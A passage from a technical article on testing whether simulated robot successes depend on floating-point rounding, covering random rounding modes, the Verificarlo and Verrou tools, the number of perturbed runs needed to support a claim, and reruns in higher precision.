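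|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rounding | Rounds up or down, with the closer neighbour more likely | The exact value, so no bias | None |
| Random directed rounding (CESTAC) | Rounds up or down with probability one half each | The midpoint between the neighbours, a bias of up to half a gap | None |
| Up-down rounding | Rounds to nearest, then moves one gap up or down with probability one half each | The ordinary rounded value, a bias of up to half a gap | Changes them |

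(Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues note that MCA's version of stochastic rounding is slightly biased near powers of two, where the gap between neighbours changes size.)

The last column matters for programs that rely on exact arithmetic. Petit and colleagues added 0.25 ten thousand times with stochastic rounding and got exactly 2,500 in all three runs. Up-down rounding would disturb every addition. It would change even 1 + 1, so a simulator that counts its steps in floating point and stops when the count equals 5,000 might never stop.

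Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues compared how the rounding rules drift when summing the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, in binary32 for up to ten million terms. They ran each method three times and used a binary64 sum as the reference. The averages under stochastic rounding stayed close to the binary64 value in all four implementations they tried, while those under random directed rounding drifted away from it in both CADNA and Verrou. Up-down rounding followed the ordinary binary32 result.

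Absorption explains all three. Once the total is between 8 and 16, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 9.5 × 10^-7 apart. After about 2.1 million terms, each new term is less than half that gap, so ordinary rounding discards it and the total stays at 15.40. The exact sum of ten million terms is 16.70. Under stochastic rounding, a term one fifth the size of the gap raises the total by a full gap in about one addition out of five, which is right on average. Random directed rounding raises the total in half of the additions, however small the term is, which would take the average to about 21.6 after ten million terms. Up-down rounding adds noise centred on the ordinary result, so its average remains near 15.40.

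Whether a check finds a problem can depend on the rounding rule, as the binary32 clock that stalls after about 36 hours shows. Suppose a plan passes because the clock never reaches the time when the simulator tests for failure. Stochastic rounding moves the clock forward in about one step out of four, which keeps roughly correct time, so the test takes place and the plan can fail. Random directed rounding also moves the clock forward, but at nearly twice the correct speed. Up-down rounding only moves the clock back and forth around the time where it stalled, so the plan may still wrongly pass in every run.

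The harmonic series also shows why a small scatter is not enough. Sums of ten million terms computed with stochastic rounding would agree between runs to about four digits, around 16.70, while the ordinary binary32 total is 8% lower. Parker's measure would not detect this, because it compares the perturbed runs only with each other. Sohier and colleagues recommend using the ordinary result as the reference value. A large difference between it and the perturbed results means either that ordinary rounding has a systematic error or that the noise has broken something in the program, and both need investigating.

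### What theory and hardware offer

*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematics behind the first of these rules. For many algorithms with n operations, the error under stochastic rounding stays within a bound proportional to √n·u with high probability, while the worst case for rounding to nearest is proportional to n·u. For a million additions, that means a factor of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. The bound is smaller because errors of opposite sign cancel.

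This helps computation but complicates checking, because the perturbed run can be more accurate than the run it is supposed to test. If ordinary rounding biases a quantity in the same direction at every step, stochastic rounding removes that bias, and the scatter among the perturbed results understates the original error.

MCA also removes the pattern from the errors. In Kahan's test of two equivalent formulas, the errors still formed stripes with CADNA but formed a shapeless cloud with Verificarlo. Denis and colleagues count this in favour of MCA, and it does give the statistics a sounder basis. But the real program's errors are patterned, so MCA replaces them with errors of a different kind.

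Stochastic rounding can give a biased final result even when each operation is unbiased. *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding*, by El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), gives variance as an example. Squaring a quantity with a random error of mean zero adds the square of the error, which is never negative, so the average comes out slightly too high. Real implementations also use a limited number of random bits, r, which introduces another small bias. For long sums of n terms, El Arar and colleagues suggest an r of about half of log2 n, or 10 bits for a million terms.

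Several AI chips now support stochastic rounding, including NVIDIA's B200 and B300, AMD's MI300, Google's Ironwood and Graphcore's processors. Most of the instructions in the survey convert binary32 numbers to formats of 16 bits or fewer, for training neural networks. Graphcore's chips also round sums and products stochastically, but only after rounding them to binary32 in the ordinary way. None of the surveyed instructions can randomise the last bit of a binary32 or binary64 operation in a physics engine, so checks on simulators still have to randomise rounding in software.

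### Inserting the noise

Verificarlo extends LLVM, a compiler framework, and handles C, C++ and Fortran. After the compiler has optimised the program, Verificarlo replaces each floating-point operation with a call to a library that adds the noise. The programmer only has to change the build settings.

The order matters because optimisation can change the arithmetic. Denis and colleagues demonstrated this with Kahan's compensated sum, which stores the part that each addition rounds away and puts it back in the next one. That correction is always zero in exact arithmetic, so a compiler allowed to treat floating-point numbers as exact deletes it. On 100,000 random binary32 numbers, Verificarlo found 7.3 significant digits without optimisation and 5.8 with the aggressive settings. CADNA and MCALIB, which work on the source code, gave the same count for both versions. A check on the source code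 can therefore approve a program that differs from the one that produced the recorded success.

Verificarlo can only perturb code that it compiles. This was easy with LAPACK, the linear algebra library that CADNA could not handle, because the source is open and needed no changes. A closed library runs unperturbed, so if the outcome depends on rounding inside it, the check may miss this. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing Intel's closed MKL library with open equivalents. But a different library may do its sums in a different order, so the perturbed program is not quite the original.

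The French electricity company EDF develops Verrou on top of Valgrind, which translates a program's machine instructions while the program runs, so Verrou doesn't need the source code. Verrou intercepts additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, square roots, fused multiply-adds and conversions from binary64 to binary32, and changes how they round. It doesn't alter comparisons, but branches can still change because the numbers being compared vary from run to run. The manual, EDF's *Verrou*, shows a one-line Python sum that normally prints 49950.0. Three runs with random directed rounding give 49950.00000000023, 49950.0000000002 and 49950.00000000016.

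| | Verificarlo | Verrou |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | In the compiler, after optimisation | In the compiled program, as it runs |
| Source code | Needed for everything it perturbs | Not needed |
| Closed libraries | Run unperturbed | Perturbed, unless the user excludes them |
| Vector instructions, which process several numbers at once | Splits them into single operations in the standard version | Handles shorter ones, but not the 512-bit AVX-512 type |
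| Code on graphics processors | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The last row is a serious limit for robotics, where many simulators run thousands of episodes in parallel on graphics processors. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues expect to extend their tool to graphics processors once Verificarlo supports them, but describe this as difficult because each manufacturer's platform needs its own approach. Until then, a team can perturb a version of the simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, but the result applies only to that version, which may add numbers in a different order than the original.

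Verrou also can't perturb quadruple-precision numbers that a program emulates in software, doesn't run on Windows, and by default skips the old x87 instructions of Intel processors. Valgrind runs threads one at a time, which can hide differences caused by the order in which parallel threads finish.

Users can also easily miss the effects of rounding when they run Verrou. They may start the simulator through a script and perturb only the script, or the program may print too few digits for the noise to show. EDF's remedy for the script problem is to read the counts that Verrou prints at the end, which show how many operations of each type it changed.

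Before adding noise, the user should run the program under Verrou with ordinary rounding and confirm that it reproduces the recorded result. EDF lists several reasons why it might not, including that the program chooses an algorithm according to elapsed time. In a robot simulator, a policy with a real-time deadline could miss it because Verrou slows the program down. The user should also fix the program's random seeds. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues did this for their neural networks and repeated the unperturbed runs, to make sure that any later variation came from rounding. Verrou's noise also has a seed, so the user can replay a run whose outcome flipped.

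Verrou also reports any operation that produces an infinity or an invalid number, unless the user turns this off. These reports can expose a floating-point overflow like the one behind Feldt's aircraft brakes, even if the verdict never changes.

### A column that buckles either way

Europlexus, a simulator of fast structural events with about a million lines of Fortran, provides the clearest example in mechanics of an outcome that depends on rounding. Its developers include the French atomic energy commission (CEA), which uses it to study severe reactor accidents, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which uses it to study explosions in public places. When the developers made Europlexus run in parallel, some results began to depend on the number of processors.

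Sohier and colleagues examined a small test case with the same problem. A vertical column is clamped to a plate at each end, and the top plate moves down until the column buckles. The model represents the column as straight segments joined at 17 nodes, and the simulation lasts 300 time steps. Ordinary runs on one processor always give exactly the same answer, with the column bent to the same side.

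They then compiled the whole of Europlexus and its mathematical libraries with Verificarlo, without changing the source code, and ran the test 100 times at t = 50. This noise is eight times as large as at t = 53, but it still changes a number by less than one part in 10^15. The column bent to different sides and by different amounts from run to run. The horizontal positions of the nodes had no significant digits, so the ordinary run's answer was arbitrary, even though it was reproducible.

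Such small noise was enough because nothing favors one direction of bending over the other when a perfectly straight column carries a perfectly vertical load. In exact arithmetic the column should stay straight, but any sideways error grows as the load increases, and in the simulation the first such errors come from rounding. If a success check required the column to fall away from a nearby robot, the ordinary run could pass a thousand times in a row without providing any evidence that a real column would fall that way.

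The vertical positions were more stable, with 2 to 10 significant bits at the nodes that were free to move. Their distribution was far from normal, though the horizontal positions were normally distributed. This makes sense if the drop in height depends mainly on the square of the sideways bend, which is the same for a bend to the left or the right. Estimates that assumed a normal distribution overstated the number of reliable bits in the vertical positions, so such estimates are risky for buckling or tipping simulations even when some outputs look normal.

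Sohier and colleagues moved one node slightly to the side, which gave the column a small bend like the imperfections of any real column. It then buckled in the same direction in the perturbed runs, and both its horizontal and vertical positions agreed to 51 bits with 90% probability. The software had no bug. The original test case was fragile in the sense described earlier, and moving the node gave it a margin.

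The published runs used t = 50, so they don't directly measure how often noise at the level of binary64 would change the direction. A similar result is very likely because, with this instability, smaller errors take only a little longer to grow. In a less extreme case, it would be worth repeating the runs at t = 53 before attributing the outcome to the original rounding.

### False alarms from code that relies on exact rounding

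Random rounding can break the kind of library function that Kahan warned about. EDF gives the example of the cosine of 42, which is about −0.39999. With random directed rounding inside the standard mathematical library, Verrou returned the right value twice and then −1.0047 twice, which is impossible for a cosine. Such libraries often add a large constant to a number to find the nearest entry in a table, and if the addition rounds the wrong way, they use the wrong entry. A walking robot whose joint angles pass through such a function could fall over in every perturbed run, even though its ordinary run was sound.

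The usual remedy is to exclude the function from perturbation. Verrou accepts a list of functions or whole libraries to exclude, and it now excludes the standard mathematical library by default. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues excluded the exponential and logarithm functions of the SLEEF library because their outputs went badly wrong when the inputs were near zero. Excluding a function removes the false alarm but also hides any real rounding error inside that function. For the mathematical library, Verrou can instead replace the functions with versions designed for random rounding.

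Compensated sums are sensitive to the type of noise. In the test by Denis and colleagues, Kahan's algorithm kept its accuracy under output noise, but it would lose that accuracy under input noise. Suppose a binary32 total has reached 50,000, where neighbouring numbers are about 0.004 apart. An addition rounds away at most 0.002, which the algorithm recovers by subtracting nearly equal numbers. Input noise at t = 24 disturbs the large numbers in those subtractions by up to 0.002 each, so the correction becomes mostly noise. The check would report a problem that the ordinary program doesn't have. Up-down rounding causes a similar problem because it changes subtractions that should be exact.

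A program may also depend on the same calculation giving the same answer twice, and random rounding can make the answers differ. EDF's example multiplies 42 by 0.1 in two separate calls and stops with an error if the results differ. A physics engine could have this problem if it computes the position of an edge once for each of the two triangles that share it. Ordinary rounding gives identical positions, but random rounding may open a crack between the triangles that a small object could fall through.

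Verrou has deterministic versions of its random modes for such code. In these, the rounding direction depends only on the operation, its inputs and the seed, so an identical calculation always rounds the same way within a run but may round differently in the next. Stricter versions also treat x + y and y + x alike, or preserve symmetry between positive and negative numbers. Another mode ensures that rounding never reverses the order of two results. Ordinary rounding has this property too, and some search loops need it.

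The deterministic modes also change the error statistics. If a simulator repeats exactly the same operation at every step, a deterministic mode gives it the same error each time, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Ordinary rounding behaves more like this, so the deterministic modes are a sensible default for simulators even when there is no visible failure.

When a verdict flips, a useful first test is to exclude one library from the perturbation and repeat the runs with the same seeds. If the flips stop, the library may depend on rounding to nearest, or the plan may really be sensitive to small errors in the library's output. Replacing the library function with a more accurate version and perturbing only its final result can separate the two explanations. If the verdict still flips when the function's output changes by no more than one rounding error, the plan is sensitive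 to that output and the flip is not a false alarm.

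## How many perturbed runs a success claim needs

The perturbed Europlexus runs were easy to read, because the column bent to different sides. It is harder to judge a plan that succeeds in every perturbed run, since the next run might still have failed. Sohier and colleagues treat perturbed runs as repeated trials, like tosses of a biased coin. In their work a trial asks whether a given bit of the result is right, but a pass or fail verdict fits the same scheme. Each run, with its own random seed, either keeps the original verdict or flips it. If q is the probability of a flip, n independent runs all keep the verdict with probability

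(1 − q)^n.

If a plan's outcome flips under one rounding in ten, the probability of missing the problem is 73% with three perturbed runs, 35% with ten and 0.2% with 59.

### What a batch of clean runs rules out

Nobody knows q in advance, so Sohier and colleagues work backwards from the result. They pick a small probability α, usually 5%, and reject every value of q that would make n clean runs less likely than α. Write p = 1 − q for the probability that the verdict holds. To claim that p has at least a certain value, a team needs

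n = ln(α) / ln(p), rounded up.

For p = 0.95 and α = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the claim needs 59 runs, all of them clean. With the same α, it needs 299 runs for p = 0.99 and 2,995 for p = 0.999, again all clean.

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when the flip probability q is small, n clean runs put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on q. This approximation is known in clinical trials as the rule of three. It is too crude for very small batches. After three clean runs, the exact limit is 63% but the rule gives 100%. After ten, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

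Ten successful runs are good evidence that the original success wasn't a fluke that most other roundings would undo. If it were, q would be above one half, and all ten runs would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Ten runs are still poor evidence that the plan is robust, because a plan that fails under one rounding in five passes all ten 11% of the time.

The 95% in these claims means that if q were 5% or more, fewer than one in twenty batches of 59 runs would come out clean. It is not the probability that q is below 5%, which also depends on how common fragile plans were to begin with.

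The flip probability describes the random noise, not the original program, as Shi (2026) points out in *Beyond atol and rtol* about a method for testing numerical routines on graphics processors. A fixed input on real hardware produces fixed rounding errors, so the probability isn't a frequency over repeated runs. A plan with q = 1% won't fail in one ordinary run out of a hundred, and may succeed every time on the same machine with the same software.

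The team also has to fix the number of runs beforehand. Suppose q is 5% and the team keeps running new batches of 59 until one is clean. Each batch has a 4.8% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean batch in twenty is 63%. If a planned batch of 59 contains one flip, the team should report one flip in 59, which puts the upper limit on q at about 8%. That flip also shows that the outcome can change under the noise the tool applied.

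### Comparing the margin with the noise

A verdict records only which side of the threshold the result fell on. The measured result contains more information, which a team can use without extra runs.

Suppose the can stops 1 mm inside its limit on average, and rounding noise scatters its final position with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The margin is then two standard deviations, so if the scatter is roughly normal, the can lands outside the limit in 2.3% of runs. A batch of 59 runs has about a 26% chance of including no such failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 131 runs.

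Twenty runs are enough to show that the margin is thin, even though all of them may well succeed. The evidence is their sample standard deviation, s, which will usually be between 0.34 and 0.66 mm and can be compared with 1 mm.

The required margin depends on how precisely the runs estimate the scatter. Sohier and colleagues tabulate the allowance needed for normally distributed results, and the last column of this table converts their values into multiples of s. Both columns use 95% confidence.

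| Perturbed runs, all clean | Flip probability that the verdicts alone leave open | Margin that supports a 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 16 s |
| 10 | 26% | 4.7 s |
| 20 | 14% | 3.8 s |
| 59 | 5% | 3.1 s |
| 299 | 1% | 2.8 s |

If the results are normally distributed, twenty runs with a margin of 3.8 s support the same claim as 299 clean verdicts. The can in the example would reach that ratio by chance in well under 1% of batches.

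One test in Code_aster, EDF's open-source program for structural mechanics, computes six quantities for vibrating steam-generator tubes in nuclear reactors. The test fails if any quantity differs from its reference value by more than one part in a million, and the original version passed on some processors and failed on others. Sohier and colleagues used Verrou to examine three corrected versions. With six runs, the tolerance for the most sensitive quantity was 0.9 times the scatter in the first corrected version and 3.3 times the scatter in the last. With 1,058 runs, the ratios were 0.7 and 3.2, so six runs were enough to distinguish a version that would often fail from one that rarely would.

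The larger batch helped with the final decision, which was close. At least one of the 1,058 runs of the last version differed from the average by 1.1 parts per million, just outside the tolerance, while the bound from the normal formula was 0.92 parts per million, just inside it. Sohier and colleagues concluded that this version barely meets the requirement, though a stricter reader could say that it narrowly fails.

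Some perturbed runs of the original version stopped without producing a result. A team should decide in advance how to count them. Counting them as flips is the cautious choice, at least until someone checks whether the noise broke code that relies on exact rounding.

On many robot benchmarks, the recorded margin is a poor measure of how robust a plan is. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the success checks of three such benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, which end an episode as soon as the check returns success. The measured quantity has then only just crossed its threshold, so the margin is tiny even for a very robust plan. Song and colleagues' repaired checks count a success only after its conditions have held for one second. Measuring the margin at the end of such a waiting period gives a better indication of robustness.

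### When the results form separate clusters

The comparison with s assumes that the results follow a single, roughly normal distribution. It fails when rounding changes which branch the program takes, because the results then form separate clusters.

Suppose the can lands 20 cm inside its limit in 98% of runs, with a scatter of 0.1 mm, and bounces off the rim and out of the basket in the other 2%. Twenty runs contain no bounce 67% of the time. When that happens, the margin is about 2,000 times s, and the plan looks extremely safe. Only doing more runs offers any protection, and even 59 runs miss the bounce 30% of the time. A normality test can't help if the sample contains no bounces.

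Clusters can also cause a false alarm. If half the runs end 20 cm inside the limit and half end 5 cm inside, the mean is 12.5 cm and the standard deviation is about 7.5 cm. The margin is only 1.7 standard deviations, which would suggest a flip probability of about 5%, even though every run succeeds with at least 5 cm to spare. Plotting the individual results makes this mistake easy to see. Recording which contacts occurred in each run also helps, since two runs can take different paths and still end with the same verdict.

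Kahan argues in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation* that, without an analysis of the program, random rounding gives no reliable estimate of the probability of rare errors much larger than anyone expected, as the ProSolveur case showed. Counting clean verdicts avoids part of this problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it supports a weaker claim. For the pair of highly sensitive equations, 299 runs supported 26 reliable bits at the 99% level, compared with 27.1 under the normal assumption. Counting still can't rule out a flip much rarer than 3/n.

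A sensible policy requires both a wide margin relative to s and enough clean runs to limit the probability of an unseen cluster. The number of runs matters more when a task involves more contacts.

### Screening thousands of candidates

The numbers so far apply to a single plan chosen before anyone perturbed it. If an optimiser produces thousands of successes, some fragile ones will pass any fixed test by luck.

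Suppose a search records 5,000 successes, of which 4,000 never flip and 1,000 flip under 5% of roundings. With ten perturbed runs each, about 599 of the 1,000 fragile successes are expected to pass every run. With 59 runs each, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.95^59, or about 48.

Fragile plans would then make up only 1.2% of the survivors. But the team will choose the survivor with the best score, and top-scoring plans tend to have thin margins. If the fragile plans outscore the sound ones, the team will almost certainly choose one of the 48 fragile ones.

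The 59 clean runs behind that plan are no longer fair evidence about it, because the team selected the plan for passing them. The plan needs a new batch of 59 runs with fresh random seeds. A plan that flips 5% of the time has a 95% chance of failing the new batch. Reusing the old seeds would only reproduce the same noise and the same 59 successes. Fixed seeds are even riskier during the search, where the optimiser can find plans that succeed under those noise patterns and few others.

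A single fresh batch isn't enough if the team moves on to the next plan in the ranking after each failure. Of the 48 fragile survivors, about two would pass a second batch of 59, and the chance that at least one does is 91%. The usual correction is to divide α by the number of candidates. For 5,000 candidates, α becomes 0.00001, and the formula gives 225 runs instead of 59. With 225 runs each, the chance that at least one plan with a flip probability of 5% or more passes is below 5%.

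The increase is modest for 5,000 candidates because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The team can also drop a candidate at its first flip, which comes after about 20 runs on average when q is 5%. Most of the computing time then goes to plans that keep succeeding.

### Misses that more runs can't cure

Everything above concerns what Sohier and colleagues call sampling error, in which the noise can flip the verdict but doesn't in the runs performed. They distinguish it from model error, in which the random noise fails to reproduce what affects the real computation. If the noise can't trigger the fault, the perturbed program has a flip probability of zero, and no number of runs will reveal the fault.

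The overflow in Feldt's aircraft brakes is a likely example, and so is a fault inside a closed library that Verificarlo does not perturb. Threads that finish in a different order can also change a result in ways that noise on single operations may not reproduce. Shi describes another cause. The usual model assumes that each rounding error averages zero given the errors before it, but structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values, break this assumption because their errors repeat. A simulator that adds the same time step thousands of times has this structure.

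Rounding noise can be far too small to expose a fault, as the false contact in PhysX shows. The threshold, 2^-23 or about 1.192 × 10^-7, applies to a squared area. In four episodes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the values ranged from 0.60 × 10^-7 to 1.189 × 10^-7. Even the closest was about 0.3% below the threshold, which is tens of thousands of times the unit roundoff of binary32, so noise in that comparison alone would never remove the false contact. Noise earlier in the run might move the object enough to avoid the contact, and the verdict might then flip, but the threshold would still be at fault.

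Some false successes have nothing to do with arithmetic. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. Song and colleagues found that the success check accepts a mouse still held in the gripper 21 cm above the stand, because it reads the command to open the gripper and not the position of the fingers. They found 40 defects that cause checks to accept incomplete tasks and 21 that cause them to reject completed ones. Repairing them changed up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts. A rounding check that passes this success is correct, because the verdict doesn't depend on rounding, but the robot still hasn't placed the mouse on the stand.

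More runs from one starting state also give no information about other starting states. A policy used in a hundred scenes needs perturbed runs in each scene that matters. One perturbed run per scene gives an estimate of the average flip rate, but it can't certify any single success.

### What anyone has measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often these checks miss rounding-dependent successes of simulated plans or policies. The miss probabilities above follow from the assumed values of q and the noise model, not from trials on known cases.

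The closest measurement for robot policies comes from a different kind of check. Zhou and colleagues built a detector that flags objects moving implausibly fast after a contact, and a human reviewer watched a sample of flagged and unflagged episodes. On the RoboLab benchmark, the detector caught an estimated 84% of the episodes with real artifacts. That estimate rests on one missed episode among 100 unflagged ones, and a sample that small leaves the miss rate uncertain. If the miss rates for the two tested policies were at the upper ends of their 95% intervals, the detector would have caught only about 36% of the episodes with real artifacts.

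Zhou and colleagues ran two evaluation passes over 40 RoboTwin tasks. The passes shared 675 starting seeds, and the verdict changed on 46 of them (6.8%). The passes differed in code version and partly in hardware, so rounding is only one possible cause.

Benchmark scores can stay stable even when individual outcomes change. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports that the average success rate varied across three graphics processors with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes agreement on such averages from agreement on each episode, the stricter requirement. If 46 flips out of 675 went in random directions, they would typically move the success rate by only one percentage point.

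*Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (2026) checked a tool for detecting inaccurate numbers against very high-precision arithmetic and found false or missing reports on 4 of 44 benchmark programs. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* (2025) made a similar comparison for single expressions. Neither result applies directly to verdicts, because an inaccurate number may never affect the outcome, and a tiny error can change which branch a program takes.

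A team can estimate a miss rate for its own simulator by planting faults in it. Shi did this for graphics-processor routines. The method caught 116 of the 124 planted faults that changed the routines' behaviour, while four checks with fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. In a simulator, the planted cases could include a clock that stalls in binary32, a perfectly straight column under load and a contact test on a gap of exactly zero. Catching all of 20 such faults would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, and faults that someone thought to plant are probably easier to catch than those an optimiser finds.

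## Re-running the trajectory in double or arbitrary precision

To see what the simulator would have computed with smaller errors, the team runs the whole computation again in a finer format and compares the two runs. Perturbed runs show only how a success responds to errors of a chosen size. For a simulator written in binary32, the obvious choice is binary64, and Lafage describes the move from single to double precision as the usual way to reduce the damage from cancellation. Binary64's wider range can also expose an overflow like the one behind Feldt's aircraft brakes, since squaring a number overflows from about 10^19 in binary32 but only from about 10^154 in binary64.

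### Changing the precision and nothing else

1. Repeat the original run without any change and compare the states at every step, bit for bit. If the repeat differs, as it may on a graphics processor, the team can't attribute later differences to precision.
2. Raise the precision of the state, the constants, the numerical tolerances and the library functions together.
3. Keep the time step, the random numbers and the order of operations as they were.
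4. Compare the two trajectories at every step, including which contacts occurred, as well as the final verdicts.
5. Raise the precision again and repeat the comparison.

In binary32, the constant 0.1 becomes 0.10000000149, and copying that number into a binary64 variable preserves the error, so the rerun should read the constant again from its decimal text. The starting state and the recorded actions should keep their original binary32 values, which binary64 can hold exactly, because they are the inputs of the run under test.

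One function left in binary32 can spoil the whole rerun, and printing more digits will not reveal it. A simple test is to convert the rerun's results to binary32 and back. If none of them change, some part of the calculation still uses binary32.

The 5 cm limit in the can task is part of the task and has to stay. The rule that stops the contact solver when its remaining error falls below 10^-6 is a numerical tolerance, and it leaves errors of about that size in any number format. It is best to rerun twice, first with this tolerance unchanged and then with a tighter one and a higher iteration limit. If the verdict flips only in the second run, the outcome depended on when the solver stopped, not on rounding.

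A fixed tolerance can also hide a real fault, however precise the arithmetic is. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026), a paper on checking formulas from causal inference, gives a family of examples in which the true discrepancy is (1/2)^(r+1). With a tolerance of 10^-6, the check accepts the wrong formula from r = 19 onwards, and with a lower tolerance it does so from a larger r.

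The time step has to stay fixed because its effect is usually much larger than that of rounding. Suppose a simulator computes one second of an object's fall using the simplest integration rule and 4-millisecond steps. The rule puts the object about 2 cm from its correct position, while binary32 rounding adds at most roughly 0.1 mm of error. If a team halves the time step and doubles the precision at once, almost all of the change in the result comes from the time step.

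Fixing the random seed may not keep the random numbers the same. Many generators use more random bits for a binary64 number than for a binary32 number, so the same seed gives a different sequence. The safest method is to record the random numbers from the original run and reuse them in the rerun.

Comparing the binary64 run with a quadruple-precision run shows whether binary64 was precise enough. By the earlier formula, the binary32 and binary64 runs separate by 0.01 after about 12 time constants, and the binary64 and quadruple-precision runs after about 32. If the binary64 and quadruple-precision runs separate no later than the binary32 and binary64 runs, then probably either some calculation is still done in low precision or rounding is changing which branch the code takes. If they agree to well within the margin for the whole episode, the binary64 result is probably accurate enough to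 judge the verdict.

The same formula gives the precision a long run needs. If small errors grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 93 bits for a one-minute run and about 440 bits for a five-minute run.

### Recorded actions or fresh ones

An open-loop replay applies the actions recorded in the original run. In a closed-loop rerun, the policy chooses its actions again based on the newly computed states. The open-loop replay is the natural test for a fixed plan because it shows whether the same actions still succeed when the simulator computes their effects more accurately.

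An open-loop replay can raise a false alarm for a policy that relies on feedback. Suppose the policy balances an upright pole one metre long. Without feedback, a small tilt grows exponentially at a rate of about 3.1 per second. If the original run used binary32 and the replay uses binary64, the pole's tilt in the replay will differ from the original by about 0.01 radians after less than 4 seconds. The recorded actions will no longer suit the pole's state, and it will soon fall. The policy would have corrected the difference long before then, so the fall is not evidence against the policy.

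A closed-loop rerun tests the policy as an engineer would use it, but it can hide the effect of rounding on the original run. A robot might miss its grasp in the more accurate simulation, try again and succeed. Both runs then count as successes, although the first grasp in the original run worked only because of rounding. The team also has to decide whether to raise the neural network's precision. Leaving it unchanged at first limits the test to the simulator's arithmetic.

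For a policy, it is worth running both:

| Open-loop replay | Closed-loop rerun | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No sign that the outcome depended on precision |
| Fails | Succeeds | The recorded actions needed feedback to work, or the policy recovered from a changed event |
| Succeeds | Fails | The policy chose different actions, so the first action that differs is the place to look |
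| Fails | Fails | The success may have depended on the original arithmetic, if the rerun changed nothing else |

### Which simulators can run in higher precision

The common engines differ widely in what they allow. These differences are long-standing design choices, but a team should check the documentation for the release it uses.

| Simulator | Usual precision | Options for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
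| MuJoCo, the standard C engine | binary64 | The source also compiles in binary32, but going above binary64 means changing the code |
| Bullet | binary32 | A compile-time option switches it to binary64 |
| Drake | binary64 | Its templates also accept types that carry derivatives or symbolic formulas, but it has no ready-made arbitrary-precision version |
| Engines built on JAX, such as Brax and MuJoCo's MJX | binary32 | A JAX setting at start-up allows binary64, except where the engine itself requests binary32 |
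| Warp, NVIDIA's Python framework for graphics-processor code | Set by each program | It supports binary64, but code that declares binary32 variables needs editing |
| PhysX | binary32 | It has no binary64 build |

PhysX is the hardest case. A team can rebuild the scene in an engine that runs in binary64, but that engine will also have a different contact model, so a different verdict is only weak evidence that the outcome depends on rounding.

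If the original run used binary64, rerunning it in a lower precision such as binary32 can still be useful. If the plan succeeds with nearly the same trajectory despite the much larger rounding errors, binary64 rounding is very unlikely to have decided the outcome. A failure in binary32 is inconclusive, because errors of that size could make a good plan fail.

Arithmetic beyond binary64 precision is usually done in software. Some compilers provide a quadruple-precision type with a 113-bit significand. For arbitrary precision, the standard choice is MPFR (Fousse, Hanrot and colleagues, 2007), a library that rounds every result correctly to the precision the user sets.

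Every part of the simulator's calculation has to accept the higher-precision type, including the collision detector, the linear algebra and the functions for sines and square roots. A precompiled library that takes binary64 inputs would round each one to 53 bits. C++ code that takes its number type as a template parameter needs the least work, since the programmer can supply a type that wraps MPFR. GPU code generally can't call MPFR, so the team needs a version that runs on a CPU.

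Precision can be raised more for some operations than for others. *Fast Mixed-Precision Real Evaluation* (2025) describes Reval, a tool that evaluates a mathematical expression repeatedly and sets the precision of each operation separately. It saves time by skipping operations whose precision and inputs haven't changed since the previous attempt. However, Reval works on expressions, which are much simpler than a simulator with loops and branches.

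### Kahan's five schemes

In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation*, Kahan compares five ways to look for rounding problems without analysing the program. One of them, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with lower and upper bounds on its true value.

| Scheme | Kahan's assessment |
|---|---|
| Increase the precision until the results agree | Extremely likely to work, but not foolproof, costly to provide and possibly far too slow |
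| Keep the precision and round everything up, then everything down | Far from foolproof, but very likely to confirm a suspicion and the best value for its cost |
| Repeat with random rounding | More likely to mislead than rounding everything one way, and needs several repeats |
| Repeat with slightly different inputs | Useful only after a proof that the program's rounding errors act like small changes to its inputs |
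| Use interval arithmetic, or significance arithmetic, which keeps only the digits it estimates to be correct | Significance arithmetic misjudges the number of digits, and intervals become too wide if used naively |

The top schemes have different strengths, so this ranking isn't strict. Kahan considers higher precision more reliable and directed rounding less resource-intensive. He suggests that interval arithmetic with adjustable precision may be a better use of the resources needed for repeated runs at rising precision, because it is almost foolproof.

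The favourable verdict on higher precision holds only if the program rounds in the same way at every precision. A program can break this condition by computing in a wide format and storing its results in a narrower one, because it then rounds twice. In decimal, for example, rounding 3.47 to two digits gives 3.5, and rounding that to one digit gives 4, but rounding 3.47 directly to one digit gives 3. A rerun that removes this double rounding changes how the program rounds as well as the number of bits.

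Kahan gives two counterexamples to show that higher precision isn't foolproof. Both are short enough to follow in full.

### Muller's recurrence: two precisions agree on the wrong answer

Kahan's version of Muller's sequence starts with x₀ = 4 and x₁ = 4.25, and calculates each further term from the two before it:

x_(n+1) = 108 − (815 − 1500/x_(n−1)) / x_n.

In exact arithmetic, the terms rise slowly towards 5. Kahan ran the sequence in 53 and 64 bits on the same PC and got these values, rounded here:

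| Step | Exact | 64 bits | 53 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8557 | 4.8557 | 4.8557 |
| 10 | 4.9880 | 4.9880 | 4.9879 |
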